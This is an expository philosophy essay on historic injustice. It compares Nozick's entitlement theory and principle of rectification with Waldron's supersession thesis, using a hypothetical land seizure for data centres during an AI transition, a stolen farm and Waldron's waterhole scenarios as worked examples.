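# Supersession of historic injustice and injustices committed during an AI transition

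## What does it mean for an injustice to last or to fade?

A historic injustice is a past wrong, often one whose victims have died, whose effects or unmet claims may persist today. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht 2025) gives the standard examples of slavery in the United States and the seizure of Indigenous land in North America, Australia and New Zealand. Philosophers generally agree that these were grave wrongs, but disagree about what the wrongs still require of anyone, now that the people who committed and suffered them are dead and other people's lives have come to depend on the results.

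Two positions have shaped the debate. Robert Nozick (1974) argued in *Distributive Justice*, part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that justice in property depends on history, so an unjustly acquired holding remains unjust until someone corrects the wrong, a step he called rectification. Jeremy Waldron has argued since 1992 for the supersession thesis, which holds that a situation created by injustice can stop being unjust when the relevant circumstances change. Both wrote about past wrongs, but the same dispute arises over wrongs that nobody has committed yet.

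Suppose a government wants a river valley for data centres and power stations while AI is taking over most of the country's work. The valley belongs to a farming people of about forty thousand. Soldiers remove them in a month, and the government pays no compensation. Fifty years later, the country is rich, with fair laws, free elections and honest courts. Automated industry gives every citizen a good income, including the farmers' grandchildren. The data centres still stand in the valley. What, if anything, is still wrong?

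The seizure in this example happens during an AI transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it, and wealth and power shift as a result. By the end of the fifty years the country has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Other definitions exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose measuring these with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

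This disagreement matters less for a question about property than the gap between what AI can do and what it has done to the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure cognitive abilities and do not predict automation, so a country could have AGI in their sense before its transition has gone very far. The example assumes only that machines do most of the work and that a state is willing to use force to get what the machines run on.

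It is unclear whether the clearing of the valley counts as a *historic* injustice after fifty years. Lambrecht reserves the term for wrongs committed generations ago, between wrongdoers and victims who are no longer alive, because the familiar model in which the wrongdoer makes amends to the victim fails once both are dead. Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, defines it similarly, as involving events so remote that many or all of those directly concerned can no longer be brought to justice or receive it. The valley is a mixed case under either definition. The ministers who gave the order are probably dead, but a girl whom the soldiers drove out at ten is now sixty, and her claim doesn't raise the puzzles that her grandchildren's claims will.

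Whether a wrong counts as a historic injustice also depends on its scale. Truccone (2024) argues in *Legacies of Historical Injustice* that if someone stole a neighbour's field in the nineteenth century, the theft alone is not a historic injustice, even if the thief's descendants still hold the field. It might be part of one if the institutions of the day systematically favoured people like the thief over people like the victim. Truccone's model case is the Conquest of the Desert, a series of late nineteenth-century campaigns in which Argentina took about 50 million hectares from Indigenous peoples and moved the survivors to land unfit for farming or cattle. The valley is far smaller, but there too a state used the full power of its institutions to take land from a community.

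Truccone also describes historic injustices as typically leaving behind an unjust state of affairs that endures into the present. This seems right as a description of the usual cases. But if it were a strict definition, a faded injustice would be a contradiction in terms, and Waldron and his critics are arguing about whether injustices can fade. The definition at the start therefore uses the word "may".

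Someone who asks what is still wrong in the valley might want to know whether the present distribution of land and income is unjust, whether anyone still owes anything to anyone, or whether the country's history as a whole is worse because it includes the seizure. People switch between these questions without noticing, and easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

### Who has what, and how they came to have it

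Whether the present distribution is unjust depends on the kind of principle used to judge it. Under an *end-state principle*, only the distribution's present shape matters, while under a *historical principle*, it matters how the distribution came about. Suppose Ann has two bicycles, Ben has none, and Ben steals one of hers. Under an end-state principle of equality, the theft improves the distribution. Under a historical principle, the new distribution is objectionable because the stolen bicycle is still Ann's.

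The distinction is Nozick's, and he shows what end-state principles leave out by imagining that two people swap shares. If one person has ten and another has five, such a principle ranks that the same as the reverse, because the two distributions have the same profile. A utilitarian who prefers the distribution with more happiness, and breaks ties by choosing the more equal one, reasons this way. Nozick thinks most people don't accept that the profile is all that matters. To judge whether a prisoner's lot is fair, they also ask what the prisoner did. Nor does a thief gain title to stolen goods because his victims could have given them to him.

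He adds that a principle does not become historical just because it covers a longer period. In the valley example, suppose the government notices that the farmers' families were poor for twenty years and pays them extra for the next twenty, until lifetime incomes are level across the country. It has considered only how much people had in the past, so it would have paid the same to families ruined by a drought.

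By most end-state principles, then, nothing is wrong with the distribution in year fifty. The verdict under a historical principle is less certain. The seizure is relevant, so the present owners of the data centres have to explain how it could have led to a good title. But the fifty years since the seizure are also part of the history, and a historical principle needs an account of how they can affect a title. Nozick asked how far back one must go in wiping the slate clean, and said he knew of no thorough treatment of such questions.

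### Debts between particular people

A claim arising from a wrong rests on what the wrongdoer did, regardless of how much the victim owns. A rich woman has as good a claim to her stolen bicycle as a poor one. Aristotle called this corrective justice and contrasted it with distributive justice, which allocates benefits by an outside standard such as need or merit.

A right is different from a remedy. Ann has a *right* that other people leave her bicycle alone; once Ben has ridden off on it, her *remedy* is whatever she can now demand of him, such as its return. Legal philosophers disagree about how a violated right leads to a remedy. John Gardner, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, gives the example of a man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon. At 12:15 he can no longer keep the promise, but he still has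 his reasons for keeping it, so he must do the next best thing and turn up late. Ernest Weinrib and other writers in the Kantian tradition focus on the person wronged. They hold that her right survives its violation as a claim to a remedy from the violator in particular. Gardner's example also shows why the passage of time makes remedies harder to identify. By the following morning the next best thing is presumably to telephone and apologise, and it's not obvious what it would be after fifty years.

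A legal remedy can also lapse for reasons that have little to do with justice. Most legal systems refuse to hear old suits, because evidence decays and people need to know where they stand. But under the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005), no time limit applies to gross violations of human rights that are crimes under international law if a treaty or other international obligation so provides, and time limits on other claims should not be unduly restrictive. If a court in year fifty turned the farmers' grandchildren away as too late, they might still have a moral claim, which is the kind of claim Waldron's thesis is about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out, he argues from principle that entitlements change with circumstances, and does not rely on the practical case for time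 limits.

*Redress* is the general word for what a wrong may call for, including returning things, paying for them, apologising, and symbolic acts such as putting up a memorial. *Restitution* is the return of the very thing taken, as when Ben gives Ann back her bicycle. *Compensation* is a payment or some other good given for a wrong or a loss, without the return of the thing. If Ben has wrecked the bicycle, he can pay Ann what it was worth. A single theft may require more than one of these. In Lambrecht's version, the thief keeps the bicycle for a month, and then owes its return and the money its owner spent on public transport in the meantime.

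Terminology varies by author, especially the meaning of "reparation". The UN General Assembly uses it as a general term that covers restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, public apology and guarantees against repetition. In the UN text, restitution includes returning property and also restoring a person's liberty, citizenship, job or home. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, uses "reparation" more narrowly, for what the wrongdoer gives the person injured, as when West Germany paid Israel after the Second World War. Harrison uses "compensation" more broadly, to include cases where no one has done wrong, as when an insurer compensates homeowners after a flood.

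Harrison has a substantive reason for distinguishing restitution from reparation. A claim to restitution is against whoever now holds the thing, innocent or not, whereas a claim to reparation is only against the wrongdoer. The company that operates the data centres in year fifty may have bought them honestly and wronged nobody. If the farmers' heirs still have title to the valley, the company would have to give up the land anyway. If they instead have a claim to reparation, they must seek it from the state that sent the soldiers, supposing it is still the same state. Providing one kind of redress also does not settle the other. A museum that returns a looted artefact has made restitution, but it may have made no reparation for the decades in which the owners were without it.

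Compensation for a wrong is usually measured against a *counterfactual baseline*, which is how well off someone would have been had the injustice not happened. If Ann would have saved forty pounds in bus fares by riding her own bicycle, she is forty pounds below her baseline. By this measure the grandchildren in the valley might have lost nothing, since they might be at least as rich as they would have been on the farms. But Lambrecht insists that a wrong is different from an injury. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who breaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away, leaving no trace. The man wrongs the owner without harming him. Whether a harmless wrong is enough to create a claim to redress is disputed, and much of what the grandchildren can ask for depends on the answer.

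### The history as a whole

In a second hypothetical country, the government bought the valley at a price the farmers were glad to take. In year fifty the two countries are identical, down to their incomes, their laws and the buildings by the river. Does the country that used soldiers have a worse history?

The seizure plainly made history as a whole worse, because forty thousand people lost their homes at gunpoint and nothing that happens afterwards changes that. It is less clear whether the seizure also makes year fifty itself less good, or whether the badness belongs only to the month when the soldiers came. This question about value is easy to confuse with the question of what is owed, because both draw on the same intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it in discussing duties to the dead: a past wrong matters partly because past people were its victims, apart from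 its effects on the well-being of people now or later. Someone who accepts this could conclude that the living have duties to dead victims, or only that the world went worse than it might have.

The answers to the three questions can differ. Suppose Ben returns the bicycle after a month, pays Ann's bus fares and apologises properly. Ann has what is hers and Ben owes her nothing more, but the history of that month still includes a theft. Or suppose the farmers all die in exile without heirs. Nobody may then have a claim to the valley, though under a strict historical principle, its present holders could still lack good title. In the case of the man in the borrowed bed, someone who values histories only by the well-being in them will find this one no worse for the intrusion, but might still agree that the owner is due an apology.

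In the valley, the most likely disagreement is between a minister who says the matter is closed because the laws are fair and incomes are good, and a grandchild who says that nobody has ever admitted what happened. They may not be contradicting each other, because the minister is talking about the distribution, while the grandchild is objecting to the lack of an admission and might be content for the data centres to stay where they are.

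## What does Nozick's principle of rectification demand?

Under Nozick's theory, the minister is wrong to think that fair laws and good incomes have closed the matter of the valley, because neither affects who owns the land. To find out who does, one has to trace the land back through everyone who has held it, including the soldiers.

### The entitlement theory

Nozick prefers to talk about people's "holdings", because he thinks the phrase "distributive justice" misleads. It suggests that somebody shares out a supply of goods and could share it out again, as an adult might even up slices of pie for children. In a free society nobody does this. People get things from one another, by exchange or as gifts, and they take some things from nature. So a theory of justice in holdings needs a principle of just acquisition, for things nobody yet holds, and a principle of just transfer, for things that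 pass from one person to another. Nozick does not spell out either principle, but he does say how they combine. If nobody had ever broken them, three clauses would cover the whole subject:

1. Anyone who gets a thing by just acquisition is entitled to it.
2. Anyone who gets a thing by just transfer, from a person entitled to it, is entitled to it.
3. Nobody is entitled to anything except through repeated use of clauses 1 and 2.

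Suppose Ann clears a field that nobody owns and sells it to Ben, who leaves it to Cass. Clause 1 gives Ann her title, and clause 2 gives Ben his. Clause 2 then applies again, this time to Ben's title, and gives Cass hers. Logicians call a definition recursive when it applies to its own earlier results in this way. Cass's title doesn't depend on her needs, her merits or the size of her estate.

The book's best-known example shows why Nozick wants to leave such things out. It starts from whatever distribution seems best, even a perfectly equal one. A million people then each pay twenty-five cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators were entitled to spend their quarters, and the people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick cannot see who could complain of injustice, even though the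 original pattern is gone.

The example assumes that people originally held their quarters justly. But people actually steal, defraud and enslave, so Nozick adds the principle of rectification for holdings that trace back to such acts. A person can be entitled to something by just acquisition, by just transfer, or by rectification.

### How far one theft spreads

Now suppose that Ben stole the field from Ann. Cass buys it from him in good faith, and her son sells it to Dev. Clause 2 gives a buyer title only if the seller had it. Ben had none, so neither Cass nor any later holder gets it, however many honest sales follow. Clause 1 doesn't help them, because the field already had an owner. Ben also has no title to the money Cass paid, since he got it by selling what wasn't his, and a shopkeeper who accepts it from him gets no title to it either.

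On Nozick's theory, a distribution is just only if everyone is entitled to what they hold. Davis (1976), in *Comments on Nozick's entitlement theory*, concluded that without a principle of rectification, a single injustice at any point in a state's past would make a just distribution permanently impossible there. Davis therefore thought the principle essential, but also thought it the most problematic part of the theory.

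This result comes from clause 3, not from Nozick's comparison of just transfers to valid inferences. He says that just transfer preserves justice as valid inference preserves truth. But a valid argument from false premises can still reach a true conclusion, since the conclusion may be true for reasons unconnected with the argument. The comparison therefore leaves open whether honest dealing could lead from a theft to a just holding. Clause 3 rules this out by allowing a holding to be just only through just acquisition and just transfer.

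Ann could make Dev's title valid by giving him the field. She could also abandon it, since Nozick allows people to return a holding to the unheld state, and someone could then acquire it afresh. If she does neither, only rectification is left, and it may well burden someone who did nothing wrong. *Political Philosophy Fall 2021* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, uses American slavery as an example. The wages that slaveholders withheld entered the economy through exchanges with innocent people, so reparations can't be as simple as returning stolen goods.

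### From a history to a sum of money

Nozick describes only the inputs and output of the principle of rectification. The inputs are information about past situations and the injustices in them, what actually followed, and what would have happened without those injustices. He expects the last to be a "best estimate", perhaps a set of possible histories with a probability for each. The output is a description of who should hold what across the society. If actual holdings differ from it, the society must change them to match. The principle might yield several descriptions, and Nozick concedes that ideas about equality, which he otherwise argues against, may help to choose among them.

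Ankum (2022), in *Nozick's Rectification Principle*, takes the statistical vocabulary literally and turns the procedure into a calculation of money. For a single claimant it comes to this:

sum due = (p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …) − h

Here h is what the claimant holds now, h₁, h₂ and so on are what the claimant would have held in each possible history without the injustice, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of those histories. This is a natural reading, but it is narrower than Nozick's original, which requires a description of everybody's holdings.

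Nozick acknowledges that his procedure leaves much out. He does not settle whether to compare victims' present position with the one they would be in if nobody had wronged them, or the one they would be in if the wrongdoer had compensated them promptly. He asks what changes when the people who gained and lost are only descendants of the original parties, and whether it is an injustice to rob someone whose own title rests on an unrectified theft. He also asks how far back rectification must go, and what victims may do to rectify injustices themselves, including when the wrongdoers acted through a government. In the book's preface, he says he hopes to return to the theory's foundations, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he never developed the book's views further or answered its critics.

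Ankum thinks that Nozick was willing to leave past injustices unrectified, and cites a footnote in which Nozick writes that "a line must be drawn". But the footnote is about the arbitrary details that any statute has to contain. The three clauses set no date before which thefts stop counting.

### A rule for when the records are missing

Most societies lack the historical records to carry out the procedure. Nozick suggests that they might instead use a rule of thumb that gives roughly the same results, such as arranging society so that whichever group ends up worst off does as well as possible. The example is surprising because it closely resembles the principle of John Rawls that Nozick has spent much of the chapter attacking.

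The rule rests on two assumptions. The first is that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. The second is that members of the worst-off group are the most likely to be victims of the most serious injustices, or descendants of those victims, and to be owed compensation by those who gained, whom Nozick takes to be the better off. So applying the rule requires information only about present shares, but its justification is historical, and there would be no reason to adopt it if the poor were poor for reasons unrelated to injustice.

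Both assumptions fail in the valley. The farmers' grandchildren have good incomes, so a policy of favouring the worst-off would pass them over, though their claim is as clear as any in the country. The valley also has good records, so using a rule of thumb there isn't justified.

Nozick says that his example may well be implausible and that each society would have to find a rule to suit its own history. He also accepts that until someone has worked out what rectification requires in a given society, nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of welfare payments there, unless rectification clearly couldn't justify it. He writes that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state in the short run.

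How extensive a state rectification requires, and for how long, depends on how much is owed. The political theorist Nahshon Perez, whom Ankum quotes, argues that strict rectification would leave virtually no secure ownership and would amount to the redistribution that libertarians oppose. In reply, Ankum estimates that reimbursing descendants for their ancestors' unpaid labour under slavery in the United States between 1776 and 1865 would take less than half of one per cent of present American wealth. Ankum concludes that the proper figure is minimal or nil, because claimants bear the burden of proof and the conceptual difficulties are great.

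The estimate suggests that one enormous injustice need not cast doubt on every property title in a country, but it covers only one kind of loss and leaves out the land. The appeal to the burden of proof is weaker. A court may reasonably presume that people own what they possess, but under the three clauses entitlement depends on what happened, even if no one can prove it. A thief's heirs therefore gain no entitlement when evidence of the theft is lost.

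### The Lockean proviso

Nozick's account of how ownership begins allows something other than wrongdoing or consent to affect a title. John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick doubts this, and asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. But he keeps a version of Locke's condition that whoever takes something must leave "enough and as good" for others.

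Read strictly, the condition would rule out all property. Imagine people claiming plots one after another until Zoe arrives and finds none left. Yusuf took the last plot and left her without one, so his claim breaks the condition. Xenia, who claimed the plot before his, therefore left Yusuf with none he could permissibly claim, so her claim breaks it too. The same reasoning defeats every earlier claim, back to the first.

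Nozick avoids this problem by distinguishing two ways Zoe might lose. She can no longer claim a plot of her own, and she may no longer be free to walk or graze animals on land that was once open to her. His proviso protects her only against the second loss, and it permits even that if something makes up for it, whether direct compensation or the general benefits of living in an economy with private property. He admits the baseline for this comparison needs more work.

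For Nozick, the proviso continues to limit ownership after the first claim, as a "historical shadow" on every later title. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea, and a man who owns the last water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. These limits apply even if the owners have done nothing wrong. Nozick holds that their property rights never included these powers, so the emergency does not override those rights. By contrast, a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, since other people are no worse off than if the researcher had left the chemicals alone.

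So Nozick's entitlements don't depend only on the past, since a drought can limit what an owner may do with his property even when there is no injustice in the history of his title. This concession is limited. Nozick expects the proviso to matter only in catastrophes, because life without private property would be so poor that few people now fall below that baseline. And the sailor gets refuge on the island, not ownership of it. The government that cleared the valley couldn't have used this argument, because nobody was going to die without a data centre.

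### Three histories of one farm

The procedure depends on knowing what would have happened without the injustice, and a small case shows how much depends on it. A century ago a neighbour with a friend on the bench took a farm worth £20,000 from the Reeve family. Their one living descendant, Ellen Reeve, has inherited £100,000. The neighbour's grandson still has the farm, now worth £900,000. Here are three things that might have happened without the theft:

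| What the Reeves would have done | Ellen's inheritance | Sum due to Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the farm and passed it down | £900,000 | £800,000 |
| Sold it and built a successful business | £2,100,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Borrowed against it and lost it to the bank | £100,000 | nothing |

If the chances are 50, 10 and 40 per cent, Ellen's expected inheritance is £700,000 and the sum due is £600,000, which is not the sum due under any of the three histories. If a historian finds that banks in the district were harsher than people thought, and the chances become 30, 10 and 60 per cent, the sum falls to £440,000. Using prompt compensation as the baseline doesn't make the sum any more stable, because it then depends on the interest rate. Over a century, £20,000 paid at once grows to about £384,000 at 3 per cent and £2.6 million at 5 per cent.

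Better archives would help with the banks, but Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that they would not help with the rest. The three histories differ mainly in what the Reeves would freely have chosen, and on his view there is no definite fact about what someone would freely have chosen. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019) applies his argument to slavery. If a slave had been paid wages, the resulting estate might now be large or negligible, depending on a long series of financial decisions. If we settle the question by assuming that everyone would have chosen as a rational investor would, Ellen collects £2 million for a business that nobody built, and it is hard to see why the neighbour's grandson should pay for it.

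Even a perfect prediction of what people would have done might not establish who is entitled to what. Suppose everyone who knew old Mr Reeve agrees that he would have sold the farm to the neighbour within the year. He didn't sell it, and a sale binds people because somebody actually agreed to it. Nozick's thief lacks title for the same reason, since his victims could have given him the goods but didn't. Yet Nozick's procedure lets an estimate of what people would have done decide who gets what. He could answer that the estimate only measures a loss and doesn't create a title. I think that is his best reply, but it is hard to reconcile with a procedure whose output is a list of holdings.

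The problem also extends well beyond the two families because, as Waldron points out, one unjust transfer alters holdings across an economy. When the soldiers cleared the valley, forty thousand people stopped selling crops. Food prices rose, farmers elsewhere did well, and some of them bought land that others would have bought. Fifty years later, hardly anyone in the country holds exactly what they would have held otherwise, and some of them would never have been born. Taken literally, the procedure requires corrections for all of them. It also covers every injustice in the country's past, whereas most claims for redress concern only one. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021) asks why anyone should imagine away a single injustice and leave the others in place.

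### What courts do with lost chances

Courts routinely put a monetary value on what would have happened without a wrong. In *Against Supersession*, Sanderson (2011) rejects Waldron's objection and cites work on probabilistic causation in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs. The judge David Jackson explains in *Some Thoughts About Causation* that a claimant in Australia can win damages for losing a valuable commercial opportunity without proving that it would have produced a gain. Courts also make these estimates when the outcome would have depended on free choices. When a careless driver disables a child, a court estimates what the child would have earned, and the driver is liable even though the child might have chosen a life without paid work.

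*Loss Counterfactuals*, however, says that private law uses different imagined histories for different claims, and that it is far from clear which is right. *Actual Loss Illusion* disputes the usual view that damages match the claimant's actual loss, and quotes a judge's remark of 1914 that assessing some damages takes "a sound imagination and the practice of a broad axe". So courts may more often settle on a figure both sides can accept than discover what would have happened. That may be enough for Ellen, since Nozick asked only for a best estimate. It helps less with the whole economy, because no court has ever tried to work out what everyone would have held.

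Sanderson aims to restore only the injured parties, meaning Indigenous groups rather than their individual members, and doubts that anyone could put everybody else back where they would have been. This gives up Nozick's description of holdings across society but keeps a claim that someone could assess. It also narrows the range of possible histories. Sanderson, who is Cree, thinks it very likely that First Nations would never have sold their lands, because their attachment to land is not commercial and the idea of selling it barely translates into their languages. For such peoples, the second and third rows of Ellen's table are nearly empty.

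### Choices made since the theft

George Sher's *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981) gives a reason to reduce old claims even if everyone knew exactly what would have happened without the wrong. If a law school rejects a student out of prejudice, and the student would have worked hard there and become a rich lawyer, the school owes the student something, but probably not a lawyer's lifetime income, because the student never did the work that would have earned it. The claim is weaker still if the student later passed up other good opportunities. Sher concludes that when a wrong leaves someone worse off than they would have been, compensation should cover only the part of the difference that follows automatically from the wrong, not the part that depends on what people later did or failed to do.

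On this view Ellen has little claim to the £2 million, since nearly all of it would have come from other people's decades of work. She has a better claim to the value of the land, though some of that value also comes from a century of draining and ploughing. Every generation adds more choices, so after several hundred years hardly any of the gap may be automatic. In this argument, those choices weaken the claim, rather than the mere passing of time. But the neighbour's family also chose, year after year, to keep the farm, and it would be odd if keeping it reduced what they owed.

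Ellen might do better to ask for the farm itself than to rely on the estimates. She would need to show only that it was her family's and that they never gave it up, not what they would have done with it. Under clause 3, the neighbour's grandson has no title to the farm, however honest he is and however well he has farmed it. Anyone defending him would have to show that the Reeves' right to the land has ended.

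## How, on Waldron's account, can changed circumstances end an injustice?

Ellen's claim to the farm itself implies that the neighbour's grandson wrongs her by staying on it today. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) calls the remedy she wants "reversion". Under reversion, the old title returns to the original owners or their successors, who can then set the terms on which anyone else uses the land. Waldron points out that reversion makes sense only if the injustice is still going on, whereas someone can ask for Nozick's rectification even after it has ended.

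Waldron replies to such claims that the injustice may have ended even though nobody put it right. In the 1992 article he imagined an act that was unjust when it was done, but whose continuing effect becomes just when circumstances change. The 2004 version is about a people whom settlers wrongly deprived of land in, say, 1860. After drastic changes, their descendants may no longer be deprived of anything that is rightfully theirs. If they are still deprived, Waldron adds, it should be possible to explain and correct that without mentioning 1860. For example, a descendant at a bad school has the same claim to a better one as every other child there.

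In *The Half-Life of Treaties*, Waldron (2006) holds the principles of justice constant. The same principles that condemned a holding in 1860 may permit or even require it 150 years later, because the facts have changed. His argument therefore differs from the excuse that the settlers lived by the standards of their day.

Harrison describes supersession a little differently, as what happens when justice in the present rules out the steps that would have remedied the past injustice. That makes it sound as if something outweighs the old claim without ending it. Waldron's own version is stronger. He insists that he isn't just recommending a different remedy for a continuing injustice. If the present holding is no longer unjust, there is nothing about it to remedy. The difference matters because a claim that is only outweighed should regain its force once the competing considerations are gone.

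David Lyons had made a similar case in 1977 about Native American claims to land in the United States. Lyons thought Nozick underestimated how much circumstances affect property rights after people have fairly acquired them. He concluded that Native Americans have a valid claim to a fair share of the country's resources and opportunities today, rather than to the particular land their ancestors held.

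### When a thing drops out of its owner's life

One of Waldron's two arguments for the thesis starts from why people should have property at all. He thinks the most plausible reason is that people make plans around the things they control. A farmer who plants an orchard needs to know that the land will still be hers when the trees bear fruit. Over the years the land becomes, in a phrase from the 1992 article, "in effect a part of her life". Anyone who takes the orchard also wrecks her plans, which is why the taking is so serious and why she should get the land back quickly.

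Suppose a family takes a woman's orchard and she doesn't get it back. She still has to live on something else, and after thirty years her work and affections have gone into that. Her claim that the orchard is at the centre of her life becomes less and less credible. Meanwhile the family has been pruning the trees and raising children there. Waldron quotes David Hume's observation that people grow fond of what has "long lain under our eye" and can easily do without things they have never had. As her attachment weakens and the family's grows, the reason that once supported returning the orchard may eventually support leaving it with them.

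Waldron gives some weight even to a thief's attachment to what he has taken. He defends this by pointing to theories of property in the tradition of Locke, which credit the first occupier of a piece of land with having put something of himself into it. Nobody else has a competing attachment in that case, but Waldron argues that if such an investment has moral importance there, it must have some importance even when the possessor has driven somebody else out. Otherwise it couldn't have added anything to the first occupier's claim.

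A thief's attachment to a stolen orchard may give him no claim to it, but that doesn't show that attachment never supports a claim. Some considerations count only when a further condition holds. A promise normally gives the person who made it a reason to keep it, but a promise made at gunpoint may not. Attachment might likewise count only for people who acquired the thing honestly. Waldron's argument is much more persuasive about the thief's grandchildren, who have wronged nobody and are attached to the orchard as innocently as anyone is to a childhood home.

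The law can speed up the process. Waldron follows the legal reformer Jeremy Bentham in holding that losing property is a hardship because it disappoints expectations, which people form mainly by looking at what the law protects. If the courts wrongly uphold a seizure and the land registry records it, people will rely on the record when they buy, build and borrow. Eventually, continuing to protect these people may be the only right thing to do. Waldron thinks this makes it even more important for governments to refuse to back an unjust seizure at the start.

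The fading argument weakens Ellen's claim, because she has never lived on the farm and has no plans that depend on it. The neighbour's grandson has a strong claim if he farms the land himself. But if he lives in the city and lets the farm to a tenant whose family has worked it for forty years, the tenant is the one with the attachment, and the argument might support giving the land to the tenant. Waldron could reply that property works through general rules and that no legal system could reassign titles whenever somebody's feelings changed. But that reply would also help the original owner, who wanted a secure rule too, not an inquiry into her feelings.

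Waldron recognises that people may long for what they have lost, and may even organise their lives around getting it back. He says this longing gradually becomes different from the attachment people form by living with a thing and using it. In the case of Palestinians who became refugees in 1948, he argues that their continued demand for the right to return isn't enough. One has to look at the place that the expectation of living there again actually has in their lives, and he doesn't claim to know the answer. Nor does he think the attachment counts for less because Palestinian leaders have deliberately kept it alive. In the 1992 article, he allowed that claims to burial grounds and other sacred places may remain as credible after a century as they were at first, since a religion can keep a lost place at its centre long after people have found other ways to feed themselves.

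### The waterholes

Waldron's other argument, from changed circumstances, would work even if no attachment ever faded. He imagines several groups living on a large plain, where each has claimed a waterhole and there are enough for all. Suppose groups F and G have 100 members each, each waterhole gives 3,000 litres a day, and a person needs at least 10 litres a day to stay healthy. Each group then has three times the water it needs. If F's members come to G's waterhole, G may reasonably tell them to go home and use their own.

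One year a drought dries up every waterhole in the east of the plain except G's. G acquired it fairly and has done nothing wrong since, but is no longer entitled to turn F away. Waldron thinks that G may even have to stop treating the waterhole as its own and draw up a rationing scheme that meets the needs of everyone in the east. That requirement doesn't fully settle how much each group gets. G could meet everyone's needs by giving F the 1,000 litres it needs and keeping 2,000, or the groups could take 1,500 each. Harrison avoids this question in a retelling with space explorers who have crash-landed on a small planet, where the surviving supplies are only just enough to keep both groups alive.

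In the second scenario, members of F come armed to G's waterhole out of greed and take half the water, while refusing to let G use F's own waterhole. The drought arrives five years later.

| | F takes from its own waterhole | F takes from G's waterhole | Left for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 3,000 litres | none | 3,000 litres |
| After the invasion | 3,000 litres | 1,500 litres | 1,500 litres |
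| After the drought | none | 1,500 litres | 1,500 litres |

F takes the same 1,500 litres from G on the day before the drought begins and on the day after. Before the drought, this is robbery by people who have plenty of water at home. Once the drought has begun, Waldron says, it is part of what justice requires, because G would have had to let F in anyway. F's presence is therefore no longer unjust. But the drought doesn't justify taking any amount. If F had been taking 2,500 litres, G would have been left with 500, half of what it needs, and that would still be unjust.

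The second scenario is easy to accept because the invasion makes no difference to where everyone ends up. If F had stayed at home, the drought would have brought it to G's waterhole with the same claim. In Waldron's third scenario, the invasion does make a difference. There is another working waterhole to the west, one day's walk from F's old home but five days' walk from G's. Had F never invaded, its members could have moved there when their own water ran out. But they have settled beside G, and the journey west is now too dangerous, so G has to share only because F wronged it.

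Waldron is willing to grant that F's adult members deserve no help, since they brought this on themselves. But thirty children have been born since the invasion, and many of them would die on a five-day walk. The children are there because of the injustice, but they have done nothing to deserve thirst. Taken strictly, the argument secures only the 300 litres a day that the children need. It extends to the parents because infants can't look after themselves, or because death from thirst is too harsh a penalty for stealing water. Waldron's conclusion covers everyone in the vicinity, "including the wicked Fs".

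Waldron also says that G must share at least until F can practicably move elsewhere. If rain refills the other waterholes and F has to leave, the waterhole is G's alone again. This can be explained only if some of G's old title lasted through the drought. F's need therefore seems to have outweighed G's claim rather than ended it.

Critics complain that Waldron rewards violence in cases like the third one. He answers that G has a duty to share because there are thirsty people near the water, and the principle behind that duty is about distributing water to the thirsty. A principle that gives a right to anyone in a certain condition also covers people who are in that condition because of somebody's crime, unless there is a good reason to make an exception. Whether there is such a reason depends on the principle, and a general dislike of violence doesn't establish one.

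### From taking to keeping

The waterholes are meant to illustrate an inference that holds more generally. Waldron states it in a few sentences, which leave one premise, the third below, unspoken:

1. Circumstances affect what counts as a just acquisition.
2. They therefore affect what counts as an unjust incursion, because an incursion is unjust only if it violates what somebody is entitled to.
3. Keeping a thing is something a person goes on doing, and it is just or unjust in the circumstances of the time.
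4. So a change in circumstances can make it no longer unjust to keep something that was unjust to take.

The first premise is hard to reject. Claiming one waterhole among dozens is different from claiming the last one, and even Nozick accepts this in his version of the Lockean proviso. The second step follows if entitlements set the boundaries that an incursion crosses, since moving a boundary changes who is trespassing. Waldron thinks the only way to avoid the conclusion is to make entitlement completely independent of the conditions in which people acquire things and withhold them from others.

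A strict follower of Nozick would resist the third premise. On Nozick's account, a holding isn't reassessed as circumstances change. F has no title because G never transferred one, whatever the weather. But anyone who wants the land back needs the third premise too. Ellen says that the neighbour's grandson is wronging her now. If the injustice consisted only of the taking, it ended a century ago, and she could ask for compensation but not for the return of the land. If she treats his possession as a continuing wrong, she has to accept that present circumstances affect whether it is wrong.

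Nozick can accept the argument but limit its effect, as he does with the shipwrecked sailor. F might have a right to drink for as long as the drought lasts, while G keeps the waterhole. The four steps don't exclude this. They establish that changed circumstances can end an injustice, but not how great the change must be or how much of the original owner's right it removes.

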